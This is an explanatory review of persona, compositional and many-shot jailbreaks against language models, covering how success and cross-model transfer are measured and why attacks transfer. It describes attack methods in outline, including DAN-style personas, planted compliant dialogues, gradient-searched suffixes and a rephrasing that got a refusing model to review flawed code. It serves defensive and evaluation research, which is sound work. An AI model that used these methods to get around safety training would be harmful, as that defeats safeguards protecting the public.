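# Persona, compositional and many-shot jailbreaks: why they transfer between models, on what evidence, and with what limits

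## What a jailbreak is, and the three families compared here

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model comply with a request it learned to refuse in safety training. Users began posting such prompts on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and developers have been adjusting their models in response since then. Some jailbreaks require a copy of the model's internal parameters, or a program that tries many variations on the model until one works. Many others are ordinary text that anyone could type, including the three families compared here. Persona prompts ask the model to speak as a character who would comply. Compositional prompts combine two or more techniques in one handwritten text. Many-shot attacks fill a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, and put the real request at the end.

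All three families raise the question of transfer: whether an attack that works on one model also works on others. If it does, a prompt posted for one company's chatbot is a problem for other companies too, and fixing one model leaves the rest vulnerable. An attack can only transfer through something the models share, most obviously the way developers make them.

### How a model learns to refuse

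A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each time estimating what is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Developers produce these weights in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pretraining, that exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them.

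Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it to imitate examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning) and reward it for replies that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). This work includes instruction training, which teaches the model to do what the user asks, and safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Some developers publish the conduct they are aiming for. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, for instance, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training but concedes that the models may not always match it. A chat model is trained for three objectives: language modelling, instruction following and safety. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that these can conflict.

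A model refuses a request for help with a burglary because training has made a refusal a more probable continuation than a helpful answer. The knowledge needed for the helpful answer is usually still in the weights. Jailbreaks therefore differ from the older "adversarial examples" of machine learning, which trick a model into an error such as misreading an image. As Wei and colleagues note, the person writing a jailbreak wants something the model is able to do.

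Under their definition, the attacker wants an answer to a prompt P, which asks for a restricted behaviour, one that safety training taught the model to avoid. The attacker submits a modified prompt P′ instead. The attack succeeds if the model's response is on-topic for P, even if it is inaccurate or useless, and fails if the model refuses P′. Any other outcome is unclear, as when someone asks about a bomb and gets instructions for a bath bomb.

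It does require agreement on what the model is supposed to refuse, and in June 2026 that agreement broke down in public. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because officials had learned of a jailbreak. Willison (2026), a software developer who collected the statements on his weblog, quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris on what had happened. Researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or planted flaws and asked for a security review, which it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and it did, after which they turned the output by hand into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris held that the model was working as intended. Anthropic called the method a potential jailbreak, but a narrow and "non-universal" one. (A universal jailbreak works for most requests in a domain.)

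By Wei and colleagues' definition, the second request is a jailbreak if the model was restricted from finding security flaws, and a normal use of the product otherwise. We can't tell which from the wording of the prompt. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried to keep such cases out of their tests for the research organisation FAR.AI. For half of their test requests, they looked for questions about information that is harmful in itself, so that no innocent rephrasing would preserve the content. Their outside experts still disagreed about some of the items on chemistry and explosives.

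### One input, several layers

A chat application gives the model the conversation as a single sequence of tokens, which it assembles afresh for every reply. The sequence normally begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the application, followed by the conversation history and the user's latest message. Reserved tokens mark where each turn begins, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these as structural delimiters that the model learns to parse. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) explains that the sequence also includes the model's earlier replies, tagged with the role of assistant.

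So the conversation history is only text with labels on it. OpenAI (2024) specified in its published rules for model behaviour that the application always sets a message's role, never the model. A developer who controls the application can therefore insert an "assistant" turn that the model didn't write. Timm and colleagues list five layers an attacker might manipulate: the system prompt, the message history, the user's prompt, the definitions and results of any tools the model can call, and follow-up messages after the first reply.

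Developers train their models to give these layers different authority. OpenAI calls its scheme the Chain of Command, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. But the ranking comes from training, as refusals do, and is about as approximate. Willison summarises work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on role confusion, in which a model mistakes text in the user's message for its own private reasoning because the style is similar. When the researchers reworded the inserted text to remove the style but keep the meaning, the average success of their attacks fell from 61% to 10%, which suggests that style can affect the model more than the label does.

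### What an attacker with ordinary access can and cannot do

Wei and colleagues assume an attacker who uses a chat interface. This attacker can write any message, read the reply and try again with different wording, but cannot see the weights or training data, change the system prompt or edit the history. Through a programming interface (API), which companies sell to developers, an attacker can often write the system prompt and supply a fabricated history. Some companies have also let developers write the opening words of the model's reply. In a 2025 document that Willison quotes, Anthropic described this option as unavailable in its ordinary chat product. "Ordinary access" covers both the chat window and the API, neither of which reveals the weights.

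Anyone can download an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues describe how a malicious user can retrain such a model on harmful examples, undo its safety training, or delete the code that filters its output. Someone who can do that has little need for a clever prompt. Open-weight models still matter for the security of closed ones, because attackers may be able to use them to find weaknesses that transfer to similar closed models.

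Hosted models usually have external safeguards, which are filters or monitors separate from the model's own refusals. An input filter checks the prompt before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer. Other monitors read the model's intermediate reasoning or look for warning signs in its activations, the internal signals that pass through the network as it computes. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) describe these systems in *Guarding the Guardrails* as safety layers around the core model, and the components are typically separate classifiers or specialised language models with their own training.

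A message blocked by a filter and a refusal by the model can look much alike to the user, but they are different obstacles. A persona that stops a model from refusing may not get past a filter that scans the answer for weapon-making instructions, and an encoding that hides a request from a filter is useless if the model decodes the request and declines. A test through a company's API measures the model and any filters together, so a failed attack there does not reveal which part stopped it.

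### The three families

In a **persona prompt**, the attacker asks the model to speak as a character who would comply. As a harmless example, a model asked to answer as a ship's cook from 1800 who has never heard of refrigeration will suggest storing fish with salt and barrels. The model could describe refrigerators, but the character's outlook has replaced the assistant's. In an attack, the character is indifferent to rules. Giarrusso and colleagues give criminals, malicious experts and unfiltered AIs as typical roles, and suppose that such prompts exploit an association between certain characters and unmoderated behaviour. They group role play with fictional framing, which places the request inside a story, and benign context framing, which presents the request as research, for example. Neither of these is a persona prompt unless the model itself has to speak as someone.

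**Compositional prompts** are hand-built prompts that combine two or more techniques, where a technique is one separable element of a jailbreak. A harmless one might ask for a pancake recipe in Latin, laid out as a table, in the diary of a fictional innkeeper. Translation, format and fiction are separate techniques here, since removing any one of them would still leave a prompt. Timm and colleagues, who call the techniques "primitives", sort them by function. A core strategy carries the harmful request. An augmentation, such as a persona or an appeal to false authority, adds pressure without carrying the request. A transformation changes the form of the text, for instance by encoding it. A follow-up is a fixed message sent after the first reply. Their catalogue holds 67 techniques with more than a hundred million valid combinations, so testers can only try a sample.

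**Many-shot attacks** rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If a prompt contains two hundred invented exchanges in which an assistant answers questions about the weather in rhyming couplets, the model will very probably answer a new weather question in rhyme too. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with up to hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then added the question the attacker wanted answered. They used a model without safety training to write the examples, shuffled them, and sent the whole dialogue as one query. The attack became practical when context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more. In its standard form it needs API access,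 because the chat products of the time gave users no way to insert an invented history.

A person can write all of these without querying or inspecting the target model. In what Timm and colleagues call dynamic attacks, by contrast, an algorithm repeatedly queries a particular model, or inspects its internals, and changes the prompt according to the results. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, describes several such attacks. Some use another language model to refine the prompts, and others follow numerical signals from the target. The best-known method that uses these signals, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, needs the target's weights to calculate which changes to a string of characters at the end of a request would make compliance more likely. The resulting string is often gibberish to a human reader.

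The boundary is slightly less clear than this suggests. Wei and colleagues let their attacker adapt a prompt after seeing replies, which is a slow manual search, although most of their attacks worked without it. Timm and colleagues count a prompt as static even if a language model rewrote it, as long as it did so only once and without seeing the target's response. The classification depends on how the prompt was produced, which readers cannot always tell from the finished text.

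### Cases on the border

The "Do Anything Now" prompts, or DAN, are the best-known jailbreaks, and researchers classify them in two ways. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) treats them as role play, since they assign the model a persona that ignores safety guidelines. Wei and colleagues use them to illustrate competing objectives, their term for a conflict between safety training and the model's other training objectives. In their view, the prompt's dense instructions for playing the character exploit instruction training, and the requirement that each answer begin with the character's name exploits pretraining, because text that begins in a character's voice tends to continue in it. These classifications are compatible, because the first describes the prompt's content and the second is a hypothesis about why it works.

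It seems best to treat a prompt with only a few planted examples of compliance as a weak member of the many-shot family. It is constructed in the same way as a longer one, and any number chosen as the dividing line would be arbitrary. Anil and colleagues themselves present their attack as an extension of earlier "few-shot" attacks. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's summary of their research, reports that the model was still likely to refuse after a handful of invented dialogues. In tests on Claude 2.0, five examples did nothing and 256 worked consistently, so a result for five examples is little evidence of what two hundred would do. A long prompt without such examples is not a many-shot attack in the sense used by Anil and colleagues, because it contains no pattern to imitate. This excludes the "context saturation" described by Giarrusso and colleagues, which buries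 a request in a very long text to push the model towards the limit of its context window.

The three families often overlap, and one prompt could belong to all of them. Role play is among the most used approaches, according to Giarrusso and colleagues, and forms the basis of several prominent families of prompts. Timm and colleagues catalogue both a persona and a few planted exchanges as augmentations, meaning additions to a core strategy. Anil and colleagues added a second technique to each example in a many-shot prompt, which raised the chance of a harmful answer at every prompt length they tried.

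Some classifications hide this. *JailBound* (2026) has separate entries for role-play scenarios, demonstrations and hybrid attacks, so a persona combined with an encoding could go under two of them. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled each conversation in their data with every technique it contained, which suits the material better. The family names refer to mechanisms: taking on a character, combining techniques so that one helps another, and imitating a pattern in the prompt.

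"Hand-built" is also a loose term here. Timm and colleagues tested 500 combinations of techniques picked by an experienced attacker and 1,000 that a program drew at random from the same catalogue. People devised the parts of the random prompts, but nobody chose the combinations. Because the program didn't use any model's replies to draw them, these prompts are closer to compositional prompts than to dynamic attacks. They show what the techniques achieve without an expert's judgement.

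### Two kinds of evidence

Evidence about these attacks comes from benchmarks and from observing how people use them. A benchmark runs a fixed set of requests on named models, and a stated judge (a person, rule or model) decides whether each answer counts as a successful jailbreak. Wei and colleagues, for example, ran their attacks on three models with 32 requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests, then ran the strongest again on 317 others that they had not looked at beforehand. Others can check the resulting success rate, but it applies only to those requests and those versions of the models. Ecosystem evidence comes from forums, shared prompts, competitions, bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and real misuse. It shows what people try against products as they stand, but few of them post their failures, so a success rate is hard to work out. Some studies draw on both kinds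 of evidence. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack a single Italian model in two-hour sessions, and collected 1,364 conversations with a known target but no fixed list of prompts. Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from published papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, adapted them, and ran them through a controlled test. They rewrote the prompts because they expected providers to have patched the exact texts in wide circulation.

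## How success and transfer are measured

Most jailbreak studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests in a test set that a jailbreak gets the model to answer, as scored by a judge. *SoK* writes this as α = (1/N) Σ Sₖ, where N is the number of attempts and Sₖ is 1 if attempt k succeeded and 0 if it failed.

Two ASRs are comparable only if researchers measured them with similar judges, requests and numbers of attempts, which they often don't. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) likens this to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A larger sample would not fix that comparison, because the two numbers measure different things.

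### What a judge counts as a success

The simplest judge is a program that searches the answer for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and counts everything else as a success. Wei and colleagues' definition is only a little stricter, since the answer must be on-topic but need not be useful. Counting this way inflates the ASR, because an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, give the example of a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. Its developers reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 and showed the opening lines of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

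Their alternative, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 harmful requests with checkable answers and a judge that scores usefulness as well as willingness. The judge is a language model with a written rubric. It decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, which the program rescales to run from 0 to 1. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

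A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no content. An answer rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores 0.5. An average of 0.4 over a test set could come from a few excellent answers or from many mediocre ones, so it is not an ASR in the usual sense.

Souly and colleagues checked the StrongREJECT judge against five paid human labellers, who rated 1,361 answers produced with 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. The refusal search's ranking of the jailbreaks for GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to place the less useful jailbreaks higher. StrongREJECT's correlation was 0.85. The comparison probably favours StrongREJECT somewhat, because it tested for usefulness to an attacker, which the researchers had built StrongREJECT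 to measure, but most readers of an ASR want to know about that usefulness too.

Judges that do read the content can still disagree widely. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave four of them the same 596 answers, each already labeled by three people. One judge was a classifier trained for this job, from the widely used benchmark HarmBench. The others were small general-purpose chat models with a short grading prompt. Gao reports precision (the share of flagged answers that people also called harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged). Each judge's ASR follows from these figures.

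| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

So the choice of judge alone could move the result from 3% to 53%. This is probably near the worst case, because the three chat models are small and Gao did not tune the grading prompt. Better models with better prompts might miss far fewer harmful answers. Gao recommends multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision, which lowers the classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. For a judge that misses harmful answers, the same correction moves the estimate further from the human figure, lowering Phi's 36% to 29%. A judge's error rate can also differ between sets of answers. Souly and colleagues found almost no bias in the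 same HarmBench classifier on their own set.

Some judging errors depend on the kind of attack, which affects comparisons between the three families. Gao took harmful answers that each judge had correctly flagged and added harmless text around them. Presenting the answer as dialogue from a novel changed between 41% and 60% of the chat models' verdicts, but only 1.5% of the classifier's. *SoK* also describes chat-model judges that misclassified harmful content in fictional settings. Persona prompts often produce answers in character, while many-shot attacks produce plain ones, so a judge that misclassifies fictional content would understate the success of persona prompts even if the harmful content were identical.

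More careful judging uses more tokens. *SoK* compared several judges with human labels on 300 items. A panel of model agents came within 0.3 percentage points of the ASR from human labels, while a single yes-or-no prompt was off by nearly 12. LlamaGuard, a trained classifier, was off by about 8 points but used one-eighteenth as many tokens as the panel. For the main results, GPT-4o scored the answers, LlamaGuard served as a check, and people settled disagreements.

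### How many attempts, and at which requests

An attacker who fails can try again, so ASR can rise with the number of attempts allowed. If every request has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, the ASR is 5% for a single attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If instead one request in 20 always succeeds and the others never do, the ASR is 5% for a single attempt and still 5% after 50.

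Chouldechova and colleagues examined this with 100 harmful requests at different sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. The average success rate for one attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures. The success rates of individual requests, however, became much more varied, and repeated attempts help when many requests have a small but real chance of success. They also point out that someone has to choose the best of the many answers. If the final judge also makes that choice, every extra answer is another chance for a false positive.

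A model can be easy to jailbreak even when most jailbreaks work poorly on it, because an attacker can switch between them. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, and only two had an average StrongREJECT score above 0.5. The best averaged 0.74, but an attacker who picked the most effective jailbreak for each request would have averaged 0.95.

The choice of test requests can distort the result. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 requests, contains 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model's behaviour on that one subject counts 24 times. Another set includes a question about marijuana edibles that GPT-4 answers without a jailbreak, so its answer is wrongly counted as a success for the jailbreak being tested. Souly and colleagues also found questions that nobody could answer, such as one asking for a diagnosis from symptoms the prompt never describes.

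Even two reasonable sets can produce opposite rankings. The main experiment in *SoK* used 200 requests from HarmBench, and a follow-up used new requests with little overlap. Nine models appear in both. CodeAttacker, which disguises a request as a programming task, had an average ASR of 57% on the HarmBench requests and 31% on the new ones. AutoDAN-Turbo, in which a language model builds up a library of strategies, went from 43% to 69%. Anyone choosing the stronger attack would have picked a different one each time. (The paper gives two values for AutoDAN-Turbo on OpenAI's o1-mini with the new requests, 66% and 36%, but the order reverses with either.)

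### Four meanings of "transfer"

Researchers use the word "transfer" for several things that need different experiments.

A jailbreak transfers across requests if it keeps working when the attacker swaps one harmful question for another. An ASR over a varied set of requests roughly measures this, and a universal jailbreak transfers well in this sense. This kind of transfer concerns a single model, so a universal jailbreak for one company's chatbot may not work on another's.

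"Transfer" most often means transfer between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) counts a prompt as transferring only if it succeeds on both the original model and the new one by the same criterion. The paper studies transfer for use in defence. If prompts made for large models also work on small ones, a company could run a cheap small model first and watch for harmful answers.

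Transfer across versions means that a prompt keeps working as a developer updates a model. A prompt that worked in March may fail in June. Measuring this requires rerunning the same text on dated versions of the model. Comparing an old model with a newer one from the same company is weaker evidence, because much else will have changed. Souly and colleagues found that strings from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the weight-based search described earlier, worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o. They suggest that developers may have trained newer models against such strings, but the experiment can't confirm this.

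A fall in ASR may also mean that the developer trained the model on the benchmark. *SoK* tested this by fine-tuning two older models on HarmBench, which lowered their average ASR by 28 percentage points on HarmBench and by 26 on the new requests. Training on a public benchmark can therefore cause a large drop, and the drop seems to carry over to other requests. It did not explain the whole gap between the older and newer models, since the fine-tuned models still had an average ASR of 32% on HarmBench, against 20% for the two newer models in the comparison.

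The remaining distinction is between transferring an attack's text and transferring its method. In prompt transfer, a prompt made for one model also works on another. In method transfer, the method used to make that prompt can produce a new one that works on the other model, whether or not the original does. A developer who blocks a particular prompt has dealt only with prompt transfer. Chouldechova and colleagues make a related distinction between "direct" attacks, constructed on the system under test, and "transfer" attacks, constructed on a different one. Comparing a direct ASR on one model with a transfer ASR on another is weak evidence of which model is safer.

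### Transfer in numbers

*SoK* offers three measures. The transfer rate, η, is the share of prompts made for a source model that succeed on a target model. The transfer ratio compares this with the ASR on the source:

γ = η / α

Suppose someone makes 100 prompts for model A, of which 40 work on A, 30 work on B, and 20 work on both. Then α is 0.40, η is 0.30 and γ is 0.75. By Cai and colleagues' definition, only 20 prompts transferred, or half of those that worked on A. γ is higher because η also includes the 10 prompts that worked on B but failed on A, and including such prompts can push γ above 1.

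The concentration index describes how evenly an attack's success is spread over a group of models. It borrows from an index that economists use for market concentration. For each model, divide the attack's ASR on that model by the sum of its ASRs on all the models, then square these shares and add them up:

index = Σᵢ (αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ)²

With ten models, an attack that works equally well on all of them has an index of 0.10, and one that works on a single model has an index of 1. CodeAttacker and an attack called LLM-Adaptive, which searches for text to add to a prompt by following the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, make a good pair to compare:

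| Model | LLM-Adaptive (ASR, %) | CodeAttacker (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 95 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 | 58 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97 | 57.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 91 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 99 | 56 |
| o1-mini | 0 | 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 80 |
| **Average** | **58** | **54** |

LLM-Adaptive's ASRs add up to 578 and their squares to 54,782, so its index is 54,782 / 578², or 0.164. For CodeAttacker the sums are 544.5 and about 32,289, and the index is 0.109. The inverse of the index is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally vulnerable models that would produce the same value, about six for LLM-Adaptive and nine for CodeAttacker. Although their average ASRs are similar, at 58% and 54%, LLM-Adaptive is close to all-or-nothing on each model, while CodeAttacker works some of the time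 on all of them.

The index doesn't measure how strong an attack is. A jailbreak that succeeded 2% of the time on every model would score a perfect 0.10. The index is also sensitive to single results. LLM-Adaptive never succeeded against Qwen2.5-Max on the HarmBench requests, but it had an ASR of 74% on the new ones. Replacing that 0 with 74 would lower its index to 0.142. All four models that resisted LLM-Adaptive are closed. Since the attack relies on probabilities that a model's provider may not reveal, the pattern could partly reflect whether the attacker could see them.

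For that table, the researchers ran each attack afresh on each model, so it mostly concerns method transfer. To test prompt transfer, they made prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B) and ran them on three targets (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and LLaMA 3.2 3B). These are some of the results, averaged over sources and targets:

| Attack | How it works | ASR on ten models | Index | Transfer rate η | Average γ |
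|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | search guided by word probabilities | 58% | 0.16 | 43% | 0.46 |
| PAP | a model rewrites the request persuasively | 49% | 0.12 | 36% | 0.90 |
| PAIR | a model rewrites the request until it works | 50% | 0.12 | 28% | 1.34 |
| CodeAttacker | fixed programming disguise | 54% | 0.11 | 18% | 0.42 |
| DrAttack | splits the request up | 26% | 0.15 | 11% | 2.62 |
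| GPTFuzzer | varies ready-made templates | 52% | 0.14 | 8% | 0.31 |
| CipherChat | cipher | 27% | 0.16 | 4% | 0.14 |

LLM-Adaptive's success is less evenly spread across models than CodeAttacker's, yet its prompts transferred best, while CodeAttacker's reached only 18%. The choice of targets probably explains part of this. All three are open-weight models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and none resembles the closed models on which LLM-Adaptive failed. CodeAttacker is a fixed template, so its text hardly depends on the source model. Its η is in effect its ASR on three more models, which may have been too weak to complete the programming task.

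The ratios need even more care, because a large γ can mean that an attack barely worked on its source model. It is therefore best to read γ next to η. DrAttack has the highest γ but one of the lower transfer rates. *SoK* suggests that γ exceeds 1 when the source model is safer than the target, so that prompts which fail on the source still succeed on the target. Averaging ratios then exaggerates the effect. DrAttack's ASR on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just 2.5%, so if the prompts made for Claude had transferred at the average rate of 11%, that source alone would have contributed a ratio of more than 4.

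*SoK* appeared in May 2026, but its ten main models date from 2023 to 2025, and several were small or old even at the time of testing. Average ASRs ranged from 17% for o1-mini to 62% for Mistral-7B. None of the 13 attacks is a many-shot attack or a plain persona prompt. The study is more useful for showing how transfer measures behave than for estimating how often any of the three families would succeed today.

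### Whether the answers are any good

The attack success rate (ASR) overstates the danger of a jailbreak that makes a model comply but also makes it less competent. Souly and colleagues suspected this after seeing many compliant but useless answers. To separate competence from willingness, they tested 37 jailbreaks in two settings where refusals were unlikely, giving harmful requests to Dolphin, a model without safety training, and harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of the answers in both tests.

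Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a measure. It is hard to grade a weapon recipe, and few people should try, so they made models treat harmless questions as forbidden. In some tests a system prompt or fine-tuning taught LLaMA 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology. In another, the researchers reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which set off the existing safety training of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

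tax = (accuracy without the restriction − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without the restriction

Jailbroken accuracy covered only the questions that the model answered, so a jailbreak with a low success rate could still have a low tax, meaning a small loss of accuracy. PAIR reduced the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy on school mathematics by 91%, from about 94% correct to about 8%. Many-shot prompts largely preserved accuracy, although they succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one test. The largest loss on Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%. An attack's success rate had no clear relation to its tax, and for most attacks the tax stayed about as high from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

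A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about stronger models. The researchers, at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from bug bounties and professional testers, and 19 used a cipher. The researchers applied them to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks. For each jailbreak, and for the baseline without one, they tried ten ways of asking each question, such as requesting step-by-step reasoning, and kept the best result. They did this because a serious attacker would also experiment.

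On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, with its reasoning effort at the maximum, lost 7.7%. These are the average percentages of correct answers, without and with a jailbreak:

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 → 39.1 | 92.4 → 87.3 |
| WMDP Bio (knowledge relevant to bioweapons) | 82.2 → 55.1 | 89.9 → 87.8 |
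| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9 → 32.7 | 71.9 → 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 → 37.5 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6 → 39.7 | 97.0 → 73.2 |

Most of the loss for Opus comes from the cloning questions, and its average loss on the other four benchmarks is about 3.5%. Even so, the jailbroken Opus did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, did without a jailbreak.

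The studies may reach different conclusions because their jailbreaks can reduce accuracy in different ways. In PAIR, another language model rewrites the prompt and may lose or garble part of the question, which a more capable target can't recover. Nikolić and colleagues worried about this, so they also tested a version that told the rewriter not to change the question. Zhu and colleagues used templates and ciphers, which keep the whole question in the prompt for any model able to decode it. They found that decoding success correlated closely with accuracy, and that Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The tax would plausibly shrink with capability when it comes from decoding and persist when it comes from rewriting, though neither team tested this directly.

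The question format also affects the measured loss. On a question with four options, a model that understood nothing would still be right about a quarter of the time, so multiple-choice tests cannot show a loss as large as 91%. In many of Zhu and colleagues' tests, the model also saw the options in plain text after it had worked on the disguised question. This may have helped it recover, but an attacker's request for a long set of instructions has no answer options to help the model.

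For persona and compositional prompts, the results for each attack are more informative than the average. Jailbreaks that used role play or inserted instructions, without a cipher, lowered Haiku 4.5's performance considerably but generally lowered the stronger models' performance by less than 10%. Longer and more elaborate prompts did more harm, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the number of tokens a jailbreak added to the question and the loss in performance. This relation held with and without ciphers. Adding techniques to a prompt may therefore help it get past a refusal but make the answer worse, especially if the model is weak.

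The tests above all used single questions. Zhu and colleagues also gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse harmful requests. The model worked as an agent, using tools and delegating work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. The largest loss, 76%, came from a prompt that uses the many-shot pattern, which had lowered performance very little in Nikolić and colleagues' tests. Zhu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They adapted the jailbreaks to the agent themselves, and a more skilled attacker might have preserved more of the agent's ability.

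## Why a prompt that works on one model may work on another

Companies train their models separately, with different data and rules about what to refuse, so it isn't obvious why a prompt written for one model should work on another. Researchers have offered three kinds of explanation: developers leave similar gaps in their safety training, models represent text internally in similar ways, or each kind of attack has its own mechanism, which other models may or may not share. More than one could be true, but they lead to different predictions about persona, compositional and many-shot prompts, and about how easily a developer could prevent transfer.

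### Similar gaps in safety training

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. The first, competing objectives, occurs when a prompt sets safety training against following instructions, as DAN and other persona prompts do. The second, mismatched generalization, occurs when the model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. Pretraining includes text in many languages, formats and codes, whereas safety training uses far fewer examples, most of them ordinary requests. A model may therefore be able to read a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse requests written that way.

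This explains only why a single model fails. To explain transfer, we also have to assume that different developers leave gaps in similar places. That seems likely, because they train their models in similar stages and any useful chat model has to follow instructions. A persona prompt should then have some effect on most chat models. An encoded prompt should transfer only to models that can read the encoding and have not been trained to refuse requests in it.

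On this account, developers could prevent some transfer with more training data. Adding examples of refusals in a given encoding might completely close the gap in safety training for that encoding. Competing objectives are harder to deal with, because developers need chat models to follow instructions.

### Similar internal representations

A model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, its representation, and recalculates the list at every layer. The representation depends on context, so the word "bank" has a different one in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) start from the "platonic representation hypothesis", an earlier proposal that differently trained models are converging on similar representations because they all learn about the same world. They suppose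 that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents a prompt in context. If so, two models with similar representations should have similar flaws, and the same prompts should work on both.

Similarity between models' representations should then predict transfer, even if researchers measure that similarity on harmless text. Prompts in ordinary language should also transfer better than ciphers if models represent ordinary language more consistently. More safety training might do little to prevent transfer if it barely changes the underlying representations.

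### Separate mechanisms

A persona, a cipher and a long series of examples might each exploit a different weakness in a model. Each would then transfer to the extent that other models share that weakness, and a high transfer rate for one would not be evidence about the others.

Whether a compositional prompt works on another model would depend on how its techniques combine. Some techniques are alternatives, so the prompt works if any one of them affects the target model. Others are required. An encoding usually is, because a model can't answer a request it can't read, however persuasive the rest of the prompt is.

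| Explanation | Persona prompts | Compositional prompts | Many-shot attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar gaps in training | Transfer to most models that follow instructions well | Transfer to models with every gap the prompt relies on | Transfer to models that accept long prompts and learn well from examples |
| Similar representations | Transfer best between similar models | Transfer well in plain language, badly with a cipher | Transfer best between similar models |
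| Separate mechanisms | Depends on how each model responds to characters | Depends on whether techniques are alternatives or requirements | Could transfer widely even if persona prompts don't, or the reverse |

Most of the evidence in this table concerns persona prompts and other short, plain-language requests. A little concerns compositional prompts, and almost none concerns many-shot attacks.

### Twenty models and 10,329 prompts

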